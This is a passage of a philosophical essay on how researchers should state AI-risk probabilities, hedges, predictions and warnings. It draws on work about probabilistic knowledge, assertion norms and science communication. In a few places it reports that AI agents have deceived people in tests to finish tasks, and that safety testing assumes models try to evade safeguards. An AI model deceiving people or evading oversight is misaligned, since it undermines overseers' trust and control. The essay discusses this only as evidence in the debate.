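### Whether a credence can be knowledge

Moss argues that a justified credence, or degree of belief, can fall short of knowledge in the same ways as a justified full belief. Philosophers have traditionally reserved the word "knowledge" for full beliefs. Bayesians, who treat opinions as credences and revise them as evidence comes in, usually ask only whether a credence is justified, and Moss thinks they therefore miss the distinction between justified credence and knowledge.

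In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified, true belief that isn't knowledge because it is true only by luck. A columnist who trusts a hoax that later comes true is one example. Similar cases arise with credences. Suppose a reliable weather site crashed on Tuesday while showing a 10% chance of rain. On Friday a woman looks at the frozen page and becomes 10% confident that it will rain. The forecasters' latest estimate, which the page doesn't show, also happens to be 10%. Her credence is justified and matches the best available estimate, but she doesn't know that rain is 10% likely. A newspaper reader who relies on a garbled report for the probability that AI will cause human extinction is in the same position, even if a careful estimate would have produced the same figure.

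The most obvious objection to Moss is that nobody can know something false, and it's hard to see how "extinction is 10% likely" could be true. Either AI will cause extinction this century or it won't. MacFarlane sets out the problem with a fair coin that somebody has tossed but not yet looked at:

1. The coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. If it landed heads, heads isn't 50% likely, because it's certain.
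3. If it landed tails, heads isn't 50% likely, because it's impossible.
4. So heads isn't 50% likely.

The same reasoning would rule out every probability except 0 and 1. Moss replies that the person with the coin is certain only that it landed either heads or tails. The argument works only if she is certain of heads or certain of tails, and she is neither. MacFarlane agrees with this reply. On Moss's undemanding account of truth, saying "It's true that rain is 60% likely" is much the same as saying "Rain is 60% likely".

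MacFarlane thinks a difficulty remains. When the person looks at the coin, she will know how it landed, and so she will know that heads isn't 50% likely. But if she knows now that heads *is* 50% likely, what she will believe after looking is false, and she would have to expect looking at the coin to lead her into error. Similarly, a researcher who claims to know that extinction is 10% likely would have to say that a historian in 2101, who gives it a probability of zero, believes something false. MacFarlane's solution is to make the truth of such claims relative to the information of the person assessing them. Moss rejects this solution and would say that people with other information can be justified even when their probabilistic beliefs are false. MacFarlane answers that people are justified when they form beliefs in a way that tends to reach the truth, and from the researcher's present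 point of view the historian doesn't.

Ordinary speakers can avoid this problem more easily by stating which evidence they mean. The historian can say that the risk was 10% *given what people knew in 2026*, and the researcher can agree with her, because both are then making claims about that evidence. This is a good reason to phrase public estimates that way if people are going to compare them years later.

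MacFarlane's second objection concerns luck. Many philosophers think that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the person couldn't easily have been wrong. Moss extends this to probabilities by asking whether the probability claim would still hold if things had gone slightly differently. The coin could easily have landed tails, and then it seems heads wouldn't have been 50% likely. Moss answers that it depends on how one describes the alternative, since the claim fails if it is described as "the case where the coin landed tails" but holds if it is described as "the case where the coin was flipped a bit harder".

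MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much. He imagines a man who says that his lottery ticket probably lost. A companion tells him that he doesn't know this, because the ticket could easily have won, and then it wouldn't have been true that it probably lost. This baffles the man, who bought the ticket because he could imagine it winning so vividly, and who still knows that it probably lost. MacFarlane advises Moss to replace the safety condition with another that excludes luck. The man's reply is also a good answer to a detailed story of how a superintelligence could kill everyone. The story may show that extinction is possible, but a sceptic who puts the chance at 1% already accepts that.

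Moss uses probabilistic knowledge to explain why statistics sometimes seem to be the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose the organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to sue a spectator picked at random. On Moss's view, they are justified in being 60% confident that he climbed the fence, but they don't know that he is 60% likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception.

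Reassurances about AI often rest on statistics too, such as the fact that people have feared many new technologies and none has wiped out humanity. Easwaran contrasts Elwood's case with one about a bird. If 90% of the birds that make a certain call are yellow, a birdwatcher who hears the call can know that the bird is probably yellow. Moss thinks the cases differ because people are legally and morally obliged to consider that an individual may not be like the rest of a group. Nobody owes that consideration to a technology, so AI looks more like the bird. But anyone who relies on the statistics still has to address evidence that AI is unusual, such as its ability to plan and to act without instructions. Greco objects that Moss's rule doesn't help with tricky cases, and the rule doesn't settle how much of this evidence would be enough to undermine the reassurance.

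### What it would take to know that the risk is 10%

Jason Konek argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* that a credence can be knowledge only if its accuracy is the product of the person's ability or skill. A card player who says that the top card of a shuffled pack has a one-in-thirteen chance of being an ace easily meets this condition. If the pack had contained only the 24 cards used for euchre, she would have said one in six. Her answer depends on which cards are in the pack, so it is no accident that she gets it right.

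To know that extinction was 10% likely, a researcher would need a method that followed the facts in a similar way, giving something like 1% if the evidence of danger were weaker and 50% if it were stronger. Suppose she multiplies the probabilities of four steps that must all happen for AI to cause extinction, and she gives each step a 56% chance given the ones before it. The result is about 10%. With 45% for each step, it would be 4%, and with 70%, it would be 24%. If she can't tell a 45% step from a 70% step, she can't tell a 4% risk from a 24% risk, so she doesn't know that the risk is 10%.

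She might still know something less exact. MacFarlane's examples of probabilistic knowledge include knowing that it is between 50% and 90% likely to snow tomorrow. Our researcher could know that the risk is between 4% and 24%, and Hinton could know that it is above 1% while having no idea how far above. A flat "10%" is therefore much harder to know than "more than 1%". Similarly, a reassurance of "less than 0.1%" is harder to know than "less than 50%", because it excludes nearly all of the scale rather than half. Anyone who asserts it without qualification needs a method that can distinguish a risk of 0.1% from a risk of 1%.

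### Hedging a claim

Someone who doesn't know a probability can still tell people what she thinks it is. According to van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, a speaker who uses a sentence without a hedge signals that she knows it is true, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. His *positional norm* tells people to use a sentence only if they are in the position they signal by using it.

| Sentence | What the speaker must do |
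|---|---|
| AI will escape human control. | know it |
| AI will escape human control, I think. | think it |
| I guess that AI will escape human control. | guess it |
| AI will probably escape human control. | have evidence that makes it probable |
| It is possible that AI will escape human control. | have evidence that leaves it possible |

The speaker has to defend the position she signals, but nothing stronger. "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to the bare sentence, but an odd reply to someone who said "probably", since she only has to explain why she finds it probable. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2019) ask, among other things, whether hedged claims are assertions at all. The positional norm applies either way, because it covers both bare and hedged sentences.

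One theory is that people hedge to protect their reputations. Van Elswyk objects that listeners would gain nothing from such hedges and would stop responding to them, and that people already have phrases like "You didn't hear this from me" for that purpose. He thinks hedging survives because it helps both sides. It lets a person who doesn't know something share what information she has, instead of staying silent or pretending to know, and it tells her listeners how risky it is to rely on her. Hedging can even make her more credible. He cites a 2007 study by Tenney and colleagues, in which participants found speakers who had made a mistake more believable if they had sounded hesitant.

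Van Elswyk infers that listeners who have only a speaker's word to go on may adopt the position she signalled or a weaker one. If she says that AI *might* escape human control, her word doesn't justify them in believing that it *will*. People who repeat a claim may also refer doubters back to its source, but only if they haven't strengthened it. Wilkins, who dropped the full-speed condition from Christiano's coin-flip estimate, can't expect Christiano to defend the stronger claim.

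Someone who says "There is a 10% chance of extinction" is asserting the probability itself, without a hedge. "AI will probably escape human control" is a cautious way of claiming that it will escape, but the 10% statement isn't a cautious way of claiming that extinction will happen, since anyone who believes it thinks extinction probably won't. If van Elswyk is right about bare sentences, someone who makes the 10% statement signals that she knows the figure. To avoid that signal, she has to hedge the number too, as in "I think it's about 10%" or Hinton's "wild guess". A reporter who quotes Hinton's number without "wild guess" makes him seem to claim knowledge he expressly disclaimed.

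The positional norm forbids people to signal a stronger position than they occupy, but it lets them signal a weaker one. A person who knows something also thinks it, so she can properly say "I think". People understate their position this way to limit their responsibility, protect their reputations or avoid giving offence, and van Elswyk notes that others can rarely catch them. They may mislead listeners, who tend to assume that somebody who hedges has nothing stronger to offer. He adds that they also deprive listeners of the warrant for a more accurate opinion.

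The careful public wording that Jacob Coxon complains about does this harm. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is likely can tell a reporter that "there are some risks" without breaking the positional norm, but readers who trust her are entitled to believe only that much. A sceptic does the same kind of harm if she is confident that the fears are baseless but says only that she has "some doubts" to keep the peace with colleagues.

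Exact numbers make it harder to understate one's credence without saying something false. A person whose credence is 50% can truthfully say that there is "some chance" of catastrophe or "more than a 10% chance", but if she says "a 10% chance" she misstates her opinion. The estimate that some press reports credited to Evan Hubinger and others to Coxon was *more than* 10%, which someone at 11% and someone at 95% could both sincerely give.

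### Predicting

A prediction commits the speaker to more than a stated chance does. Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, propose that people may predict something only if they properly expect it, meaning they think it more likely than not and have evidence to support that. They rank predictions above guesses but below assertions and guarantees. A guess needs no evidence and earns the speaker no credit if it comes true, a prediction needs some evidence and earns partial credit, an assertion needs knowledge and earns full credit, and a guarantee requires knowing that one knows and earns a bonus.

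By this standard, a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 10% is not entitled to predict it. She may predict that humanity will survive, which she thinks 90% likely, and still warn people urgently about the other 10%. So Hinton's distinction between warning and predicting is real, and if humanity survives to 2101, his warning will not have been a false prediction.

The weaker standard applies to people who say that they are predicting. Cariani, in *On Predicting*, observes that "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" sounds fine. Without "I predict that", it sounds as bad as the rain sentence. Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, makes a similar point about a naval captain who tells his lieutenant "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." Asked how he knows, the captain admits that he doesn't and says that this is his prediction.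 Benton thinks the captain has to retreat because his original sentence committed him to knowing. Someone who says "Everyone will die" therefore can't claim the weaker standard merely because she is talking about the future, but she could if she said "I predict that everyone will die."

Cariani thinks that "more likely than not" is too strict a standard for predictions. A football fan can predict that Spain will win the World Cup without thinking that Spain has more than a 50% chance. Cariani requires only that the person making the prediction think the outcome more likely than each relevant alternative. Under this rule, the researcher who gave a 40% chance that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence, and less to each of three other outcomes, could predict extinction if the question was which of the four would happen. Benton and Turri make some allowance for contests with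 many entrants, but their rule would ordinarily forbid her prediction. Many readers would take "I predict that everyone would die" to mean that she thinks it more likely than not, so if she relies on Cariani's rule, she should state the 40% as well.

Cariani also requires a serious possibility that evidence will turn up to settle the matter. He thinks the prediction "A city will never be built here" meets this requirement because somebody will find out if it is false, even though nobody may ever find out if it is true. A prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 passes for the same reason, since anyone alive in 2101 could refute it, although nobody could confirm it. Without the date, the prediction fails because nobody would be left to confirm it after an extinction, and until then nobody could refute it, since the extinction might still come. By Cariani's standard, the undated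 prediction is defective even if the evidence for it is good.

### Two people who say 10%

Ruth has studied AI risk for years, Owen has barely looked into it, and both sincerely put the chance of extinction at 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they share a crude picture of the danger. Some fraction of the AI systems built with present methods would turn on humanity if they could, and humanity will die out if the first system powerful enough to destroy it is one of these. The chance of extinction then equals that fraction, but neither Ruth nor Owen is sure what the fraction is.

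| | Possible fractions | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8% or 12%, equally likely | 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 12% = 10% |
| Owen | 1% (probability 0.9) or 91% (probability 0.1) | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10% |

A laboratory now tests one weaker system, in conditions that both of them accept as a fair trial, and it turns on its makers. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a piece of evidence E:

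P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Ruth and Owen had both given this result a probability of 0.1, so P(E) = 0.1. For Ruth, the probability that the fraction is 12% rises from 0.5 to 0.12 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.6. Her estimate of the chance of extinction becomes 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 8% = 10.4%. For Owen, the probability that the fraction is 91% rises from 0.1 to 0.91 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.91. His estimate becomes 0.91 × 91% + 0.09 × 1%, or about 83%. If the system had behaved well, Ruth's estimate would have stayed just below 10% and Owen's would have dropped to 1.9%.

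In this model, one bad result raises a person's estimate by the variance of her opinion about the fraction, divided by her original estimate. Ruth and Owen gave the same estimate, so the increases differ only because their variances differ, and neither of them mentioned a variance.

Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, draw the same distinction for intelligence analysts. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election because a rigorous study shows that the race is even, or because she hasn't studied the race at all. They call the quality of her basis *confidence* and divide it into three parts:

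- how reliable her evidence is, and so how little she depends on her prior assumptions
- how widely reasonable people could differ about the probability
- how much further study would be likely to change it

Ruth does better than Owen on all three, but an estimate can do well on one and poorly on another. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative, and that reasonable people will disagree about it. Yet few analysts would expect more study to change their estimates in time. Estimates of AI risk could be just as speculative but much more likely to change, since laboratories keep testing new models.

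Under classical decision theory, a government that had to make one decision today and couldn't learn anything more should treat Ruth's 10% and Owen's 10% alike. The difference between the two estimates matters when the government can wait. If Owen is its adviser, it should run the test before doing anything drastic, because the result will move his estimate to 83% or below 2%, but the test is hardly worth running if Ruth is its adviser.

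President Obama had to make this kind of judgement about Osama bin Laden. When intelligence officials told him in 2010 that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, he asked them to look for better evidence. By the spring of 2011 they had run out of ways to get it, and the occupants might leave at any time, so he ordered a raid. The CIA's deputy director had put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, while the head of the CIA's bin Laden team had put it at 95%. Obama asked why the estimates differed, and the deputy director said that the agency's mistakes over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

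Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use information about confidence. They gave 223 national security professionals at the National War College hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and varied the probability and the accompanying notes on confidence. All three kinds of note affected the answers. The note on whether further study might change the estimate affected people's wish to gather more information at least twice as much as it affected any of their other judgements. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online, with no special training, could consistently tell the three kinds of information apart when making their own forecasts. Hypothetical scenarios can't show how much such notes would influence a real decision, but the results suggest that a lay audience could understand them.

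Researchers who talk about AI risk could supply this information in a few words. They could give a range, as Ruth does when she says "between 8% and 12%". Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a kind of range, with a rough lower limit and no upper one. A range isn't enough for Owen, because "between 1% and 91%" would hide how strongly he leans towards the low end. He would do better to say "About 10%, but I know very little, and one bad test result would take me past 80%."

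## What scientists owe a lay audience

How much a researcher has to spell out depends on her audience. Colleagues can often fill in what she leaves out, including evidence against her claim. Some philosophers think scientists may therefore tell one another things they shouldn't say on television.

### Speaking to colleagues

Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2021 that scientists may properly publish conclusions that are false, that the evidence as a whole doesn't support, and that they don't believe. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who from 1907 to 1912 defended the theory that X-rays and gamma rays are particles of matter. In 1908 he told readers of *Nature* that there was "experimental proof" of this for gamma rays. He knew that most of the evidence was against him, and in a private letter of 1910 he claimed only to have the best model for the time being.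 In 1912 physicists found that crystals diffract X-rays, which ruled out his theory. By then his papers had prompted much useful research, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1915.

Dang and Bright think that science needs people like Bragg. If scientists published only what the total evidence supported, they could hardly ever publish a surprising result, because most of the earlier evidence would be against it. Dang and Bright propose a looser standard that considers only the new study, assuming it was done properly, and the earlier work that the field expects its members to take into account. A conclusion is fit to publish if it would be justified supposing there were no other evidence.

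Dethier (2022), in *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, replies that scientists follow the same norms as everyone else, and that shared assumptions explain the difference. Suppose Kim and Mira agree to assume Q for the sake of argument. Mira works out that P follows and says "Therefore, P!" She doesn't know P, but Kim can't fault her, because they both know what they assumed. Dethier thinks scientific papers work similarly. Experts already know the earlier results and disagree about what they show, so an author sets the disputed results aside and reports what the new evidence indicates by itself. Dethier supports this by pointing to review articles, which scientists would hardly need if every paper weighed all the evidence.

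AI safety researchers make assumptions like Kim and Mira's all the time. When they test safeguards, they often assume the model is trying to get around them, because they want the safeguards to hold even if it is. In a seminar, a researcher can say "The model will hide its plans from us" because everyone there knows she is making that assumption, but a television viewer would think she was describing a real machine.

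Neither defence covers what she says to the viewer. Dang and Bright exclude statements to the public and policymakers from their argument, with good reason. A false theory in a physics journal does some good because other physicists will test it, but viewers can't test it. Dethier's defence works only if the audience knows what the speaker has set aside.

Dethier gives the example of Edward, a climate scientist whose new method, taken by itself, suggests that humans have caused less warming than scientists thought. Edward knows that thirty years of research point the other way and that his method probably has a flaw, though he can't find it. He also knows that outlets hostile to climate science will pick up his paper. He publishes anyway, writing that the new evidence "strongly indicates" a smaller human contribution. His colleagues take this as a reason to examine the method, but the outlets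 treat it as grounds for doing nothing about climate change. Dethier compares Edward to an actor who shouts "Fire!" knowing that the audience doesn't realise she is acting.

Anyone can read most AI papers free online, and journalists search them for striking results, so an AI researcher can easily end up in Edward's position, whether her result is alarming or comforting. Dethier advises scientists to hedge when a claim is likely to reach the public. He admits that authors often can't predict who will read them, and that the wording most useful to experts may be the easiest for others to misread.

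### Saying how strong the evidence is

Mikkel Gerken thinks speakers must be able to state their reasons, and he holds scientists and journalists who address the public to a stricter rule. Under his *Justification Explication Norm*, they should include, whenever feasible, "appropriate aspects of the nature and strength of scientific justification, or lack thereof".

Researchers who make a public claim must have grounds for it and state them. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk. They could have met this norm by adding one sentence, saying that restrictions might concentrate AI in a few hands and that this was an argument about how societies cope with shocks, not a measurement.

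Paul Christiano's sentence in Toronto, "I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next ..." would need more work. A version that meets the norm might run:

> I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. I'd put the chance at about 50% if companies go on at full speed, and lower if governments slow them down. In tests, AI agents have already deceived people to finish a task. But no test shows that future systems could take over, or that we'd fail to stop them. Those are my own judgements, and other researchers who know the same evidence think the risk is much smaller.

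This explanation takes about half a minute and tells listeners that the claim about deception comes from experiments and the claim about takeover doesn't. Speakers don't always have half a minute, which is why Gerken says "whenever feasible". Yudkowsky and Soares had room for such an explanation in their book, though not in its title.

Gerken (2023) explains in *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?* that the norm should let lay people recognise that a claim has proper scientific support, without turning them into experts. A patient, for example, accepts her doctor's word about an antibiotic because she can see that the doctor is credible on the subject. The norm should also make the public about as confident as the scientists are, since Gerken thinks that too much public confidence in a hypothesis may be as harmful as too little. He argues on OUPblog that lay people should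 have light duties and those who address them fairly demanding ones, because lay people are the least able to judge what scientists tell them.

The comparison with a doctor doesn't fit every claim about AI. Doctors have treated millions of infections, but nobody has any experience of AI takeovers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. If they are right, the public has nobody to defer to about the size of the risk, though it can still defer to evaluators about what the tests found. A speaker who doesn't separate her guesses about the risk from her test results makes the guesses seem as credible as the results. People who offer reassurance can make the same mistake, for example by moving from "this model passed our tests" to "AI is under control".

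### Standards that the public doesn't share

Listeners may understand the evidence for a claim and still reject the standards by which a scientist judged that evidence sufficient. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, imagine a team that finds a drug effective against Parkinson's disease in rodents. Some of the researchers would be willing to say that the drug slows the disease. Others would first want to know how it works, or would distrust inferences from rodents to people. Ward and Creel think both attitudes are reasonable and recommend a claim that everyone on the team can accept. The team could say that the drug slows the disease in rodents by four to six weeks, or that it slows the disease in people if they respond as rodents do.

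Ward and Creel's reason is political and comes from a liberal tradition in which a government may coerce people only for reasons it can justify to all of them. Scientific claims often serve as such reasons, so scientists who use contested standards without saying so are settling a public question privately. People need to share only the standards, by which Ward and Creel mean those people would share if they had studied the subject. Nobody has to agree on the claim itself, not even scientists. Ward and Creel think governments acted properly when they introduced some measures early in the Covid pandemic before scientists agreed that the measures worked. Agreement can also be deliberately prevented, as when tobacco companies paid researchers to prevent it about smoking.

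Many disputes about AI risk are disputes about standards. Researchers disagree about whether deception in an artificial test predicts deception in ordinary use, and about whether past technologies are a good guide to this one. A speaker can state the disputed assumption as a condition. Somebody worried about AI might say, "If more capable agents behave as today's do in these tests, we could lose control of them," and a sceptic might say, "If AI spreads as gradually as electricity did, we'll have time to adapt." Ward and Creel admit that a claim can have so many conditions that the public can't understand it, and they offer no rule for such cases. They also admit that hedging leaves the contested question for officials to settle, but officials, unlike scientists, can put it to a vote.

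Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeal to the same liberal tradition. Somebody who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby, they write, doesn't owe anyone a reason. But a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and she can get the explanation only from the forecaster. They consider a law restricting the open release of AI models, which anyone can then download and modify. The law would cost some companies and users much more than others, and those people could fairly ask why they should make a sacrifice for a speculative risk. (Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the numbers themselves are worthless, which a later section covers.)

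Ward and Creel's advice applies whenever a scientist's work enters public debate, while Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of forecasts in policy. But Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is stricter. They say governments shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasonable people could have rejected the case for closing schools in the spring of 2020, so this principle would forbid measures that Ward and Creel accept. It also restricts the use of warnings more than reassurances, because a government that leaves companies alone isn't coercing them. But people endangered by a company could ask for an explanation too. If a legislature rejected a safety law because it expected the law to make AI more dangerous, it would be acting on a forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor make themselves, and citizens could reasonably expect them to explain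 it.

### When a warning is better than silence

Geoffrey Hinton calls his 10% a guess and still thinks that his warning is sound. To see when this is reasonable, let p be the probability that a danger is real and K the cost of a needless alarm. Let L be the loss from silence when the danger is real, beyond what it would have cost to heed a warning. A warning is wasted only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × K. The expected cost of silence is p × L. Warning is therefore better when

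p × L > (1 − p) × K

Adding p × K to both sides gives p × (K + L) > K, so a person should warn when

p > K / (K + L)

Suppose an evaluator suspects that criminals could use a new model to attack hospital computers. A warning would cause a month's delay, which would cost $20 million but let engineers fix the problem. An attack would do $1 billion of damage. Then K, the cost of a needless warning, is $20 million, and L, the extra cost of staying silent if an attack would happen, is $980 million. She should warn if p, the probability of an attack, is above 20/1,000, or 2%. If she thinks an attack is 5% likely, a warning has an expected cost of 0.95 × 20, or $19 million, and silence has an expected cost of 0.05 × 980, or $49 million. If she thinks it is 1% likely, the expected costs are $19.8 million and $9.8 million, so she should not warn.

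The chance that her colleagues will ignore her doesn't change the threshold, because an ignored warning neither costs money nor prevents damage. But the threshold rises if heeding her would do little good. If the delay would prevent only a tenth of the damage, L falls to $80 million and the threshold becomes 20%. So it matters a great deal whether someone who warns of an AI catastrophe can also recommend something that would help.

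When the danger is extinction, the loss L is so large that almost any probability p seems high enough to justify a warning. This is why Hinton can accept a guess at p, but this reasoning holds only if K, the harm from needless restrictions, is small compared with L. Suppose needless restrictions had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction, for reasons like those Narayanan and Kapoor give. Then K would be 5% of L, and the threshold for warning would be 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, however large L was. People may therefore agree about p but disagree about whether to warn because they disagree about K.

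### Who should weigh the costs

The evaluator can't apply this rule without deciding how bad a needless delay would be compared with an attack on hospitals, and that is a question of values. Richard Rudner in 1953 and Heather Douglas in 2009 based the *argument from inductive risk* on this point, as Ward and Creel explain. How strong the evidence must be before a scientist accepts a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to accept a false one or reject a true one. Rudner and Douglas conclude that scientists can't keep values out of science. If the evaluator announces at 5% that "this model is dangerous", she has decided on everyone's behalf which mistake would be worse.

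Gregor Betz argues that a scientist can report a probability, such as 5%, and let others do the weighing. In his view, scientists can hedge a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", and then they have no value judgement left to make. He thinks this suits a democracy, in which experts should describe the facts and elected officials should choose the goals.

Ward and Creel don't think this succeeds. Hardly any useful claim is as certain as "coal burns". A scientist could safely predict that average surface temperatures will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, but nobody could use that prediction to make plans. Saying that the risk from AI is between 0% and 100% would be just as safe and useless. Ward and Creel also cite Daniel Steel, who points out that scientists can be uncertain even about what the present evidence shows. The evaluator had to decide that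 her evidence was enough to say 5% rather than 2% or 15%.

A further difficulty for Betz is that the public can't weigh a danger nobody has mentioned, so the evaluator has to use her own view of the costs to decide whether to speak at all. Once she has decided to speak, Betz's advice is good. If she says "about 5%", people who care more or less than she does about delays can draw their own conclusions.

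### What a warning commits the speaker to

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neri Marsili argued in 2015 that whatever norm governs assertion probably governs warning too. Someone who says "I warn you that I ate all your biscuits" needs the same grounds as someone who says "I ate all your biscuits". On this view, "I warn you that AI will kill everyone" requires as much evidence as "AI will kill everyone". A small probability can still justify a warning, so the evaluator who thinks an attack is 5% likely may warn people that it is possible, or 5% likely, but not that it will happen.

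Marsili's later *Towards a Unified Theory of Illocutionary Normativity* suggests that some rules for speaking follow from the purpose of the speech act. Advice is supposed to get people to do what is good for them, so a cooperative adviser recommends only what she believes to be in their interest. By the same reasoning, if a warning is supposed to help people avoid harm, a cooperative speaker gives one only when she believes they would be better off heeding it, which brings back the threshold. A proper warning would then have to be worth heeding and make a claim the speaker has grounds for.

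People often warn others without using the word "warning". "The ice over there is very thin" is a warning if somebody is about to step on it. The speaker needs good grounds for thinking the ice is thin, but she needn't think anybody will fall through. Researchers can warn the public about AI in the same way. "AI agents have deceived people in tests, and developers can't yet reliably prevent it" describes a hazard, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for any particular disaster.

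### The burden of proof

Sceptics about AI risk often say that people who predict a catastrophe must prove it, and people who fear a catastrophe often answer that developers must prove their systems safe. People who warn need grounds for thinking that p is above the threshold K / (K + L), and people who reassure need grounds for thinking that it is below. If K and L are equal, the threshold is 50% and the two tasks look equally demanding. If the threshold is 2%, a person who warns has to rule out only probabilities below 2%, while a person who reassures has to rule out all those above it.

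How probable a danger must be to justify a warning depends on what the person giving the warning wants people to do. Companies can publish their safety tests cheaply, so even a slight suspicion might justify asking them to. A worldwide ban on more capable models would be very expensive, and might be justified only if the probability were at least 20%. Good evidence that the risk is about 5% would therefore support publishing the tests but not the ban, so a sceptic who presented that evidence would have rebutted only the case for the ban.

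Researchers who warn about AI risk and those who dismiss it both need some grounds for their claims. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine them predicting an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without evidence, even though a landing might be disastrous. If a frightening story were enough to shift the burden of proof, anyone could make other people pay for precautions by inventing one. But "we'll be fine" is also a claim about the future. A sceptic who doesn't want to defend it can say only that those giving warnings haven't made their case, which is mostly what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the probabilities. This leaves the size of the risk open, so it shouldn't comfort anyone very much.

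What researchers owe the public also depends on their access to evidence. A company can test its own models in ways that outsiders can't. Gerken gives heavier duties to people who are better equipped to carry them out, so on his principle a company that calls its model safe owes the public more evidence than an outsider who calls it suspicious. Independent academics who are sceptical about AI risk in general have no better access than their opponents, so the principle gives no reason to ask more of them.

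### Whether researchers say what they think

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused people in AI safety of hiding their real views from politicians and the public. They described people who privately wanted to halt the race towards more powerful AI but publicly backed milder measures to seem reasonable. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, and argued that it kept others from learning how many people shared their fears. Nate Soares made a gentler version of the complaint in 2025. He urged researchers to state their fears plainly, and thought people who sound embarrassed by their concerns teach listeners to dismiss those concerns. Jacob Coxon's account of executives who voice fear only in private supports both complaints.

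Narayanan and Kapoor think the error is in the other direction, toward overestimating the risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then they work with others who believe the same. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. They suspect a similar bias among forecasters, since people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that this doesn't show that any particular forecaster is biased.

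These charges are compatible, because Leahy, Alfour and Soares compare what researchers say with what they believe, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare what researchers believe with the evidence. The field could be too pessimistic while many of its members sound less pessimistic than they are. In that case the public might hear roughly the right level of concern, but only by luck. Neither charge has strong evidence so far. Coxon and the others report what they have seen, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe pressures that would tend to inflate estimates but don't measure the effect.

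The philosopher Stephen John has questioned whether scientists owe the public sincerity at all. According to *Science journalism and epistemic virtues in science communication*, which defends sincerity, transparency and honesty, he wants to shift attention from individual scientists to the institutions behind them. This makes sense for a vaccine, because patients need to know whether the evidence has satisfied regulators, and one immunologist's private opinion matters little. But no institution has an established procedure for estimating the likelihood of an AI takeover. When a researcher says "I think there is a high risk", she is mostly offering her own opinion, so the public learns very little if she isn't sincere.

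Van Elswyk's positional norm permits understatement, because it allows researchers to signal less than they know. Gerken's norm forbids it, because researchers who make good evidence sound weak misreport its strength. But Gerken's norm covers evidence, not conviction, so the uneasy evaluator in the biological-weapons example satisfies it by describing her tests. If a journalist asks what she personally thinks, she should also mention her unease and say that the tests don't support it.

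Candour doesn't require researchers to volunteer everything they believe. Suppose a researcher believes that only a halt to development would make people safe, and a senator asks her about a bill that would make companies report accidents. She can honestly say that the bill would help. If she says it would deal with the danger, she is saying something she believes is false. If the senator asks what she thinks the country should do and she mentions only the bill, she misleads him without saying anything false. A researcher who privately thinks the subject is nonsense would mislead him in the same way by praising the bill as a sensible precaution.

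### Persuasive messages and warranted ones

Soares's advice is partly about honesty and partly about tactics, since he also thinks that audiences respond better to frank warnings than people expect. Experiments can test whether they do. In experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published in 2025, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about existential catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This helps campaigners answer critics who had said that talk of extinction would distract the public from those harms, but it isn't evidence that the headlines were true.

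Gerken also defends his norm on empirical grounds. On OUPblog he writes that explaining the evidence may make people across the political spectrum readier to accept a polarising claim, though he says elsewhere that the norm still needs direct tests. Suppose those tests showed that "everyone will die" persuaded many more people than Christiano's sentence with its evidence attached. A researcher who believed that the risk was 50% still couldn't properly assert that everyone will die, because an assertion persuades people largely by leading them to assume that the speaker has grounds for it. Likewise, a company couldn't properly tell its customers that "AI is just another tool" merely because a focus group showed that the claim calms them.

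Researchers can still use studies of persuasion to choose among things they are entitled to say. They can learn which examples people remember, or whether "one in ten" is clearer than "10%". Other cases are harder. When Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI was the most likely reason most of them would die, he was entitled to say it if he had a credence even a little above one in five and good grounds for it. But many listeners probably took him to mean that AI would more likely than not kill them. He could have prevented this by stating his credence.

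## Claims about what experts believe, and jointly signed statements

Many speakers appeal to expert opinion rather than their own judgement, saying that "most experts" fear an AI catastrophe or that only a noisy fringe does. Anyone can check these claims today against surveys of researchers, which isn't possible for a prediction that AI will cause extinction. It's therefore fair to expect speakers to know that a claim about experts is true before they state it without qualification.

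### What the surveys found

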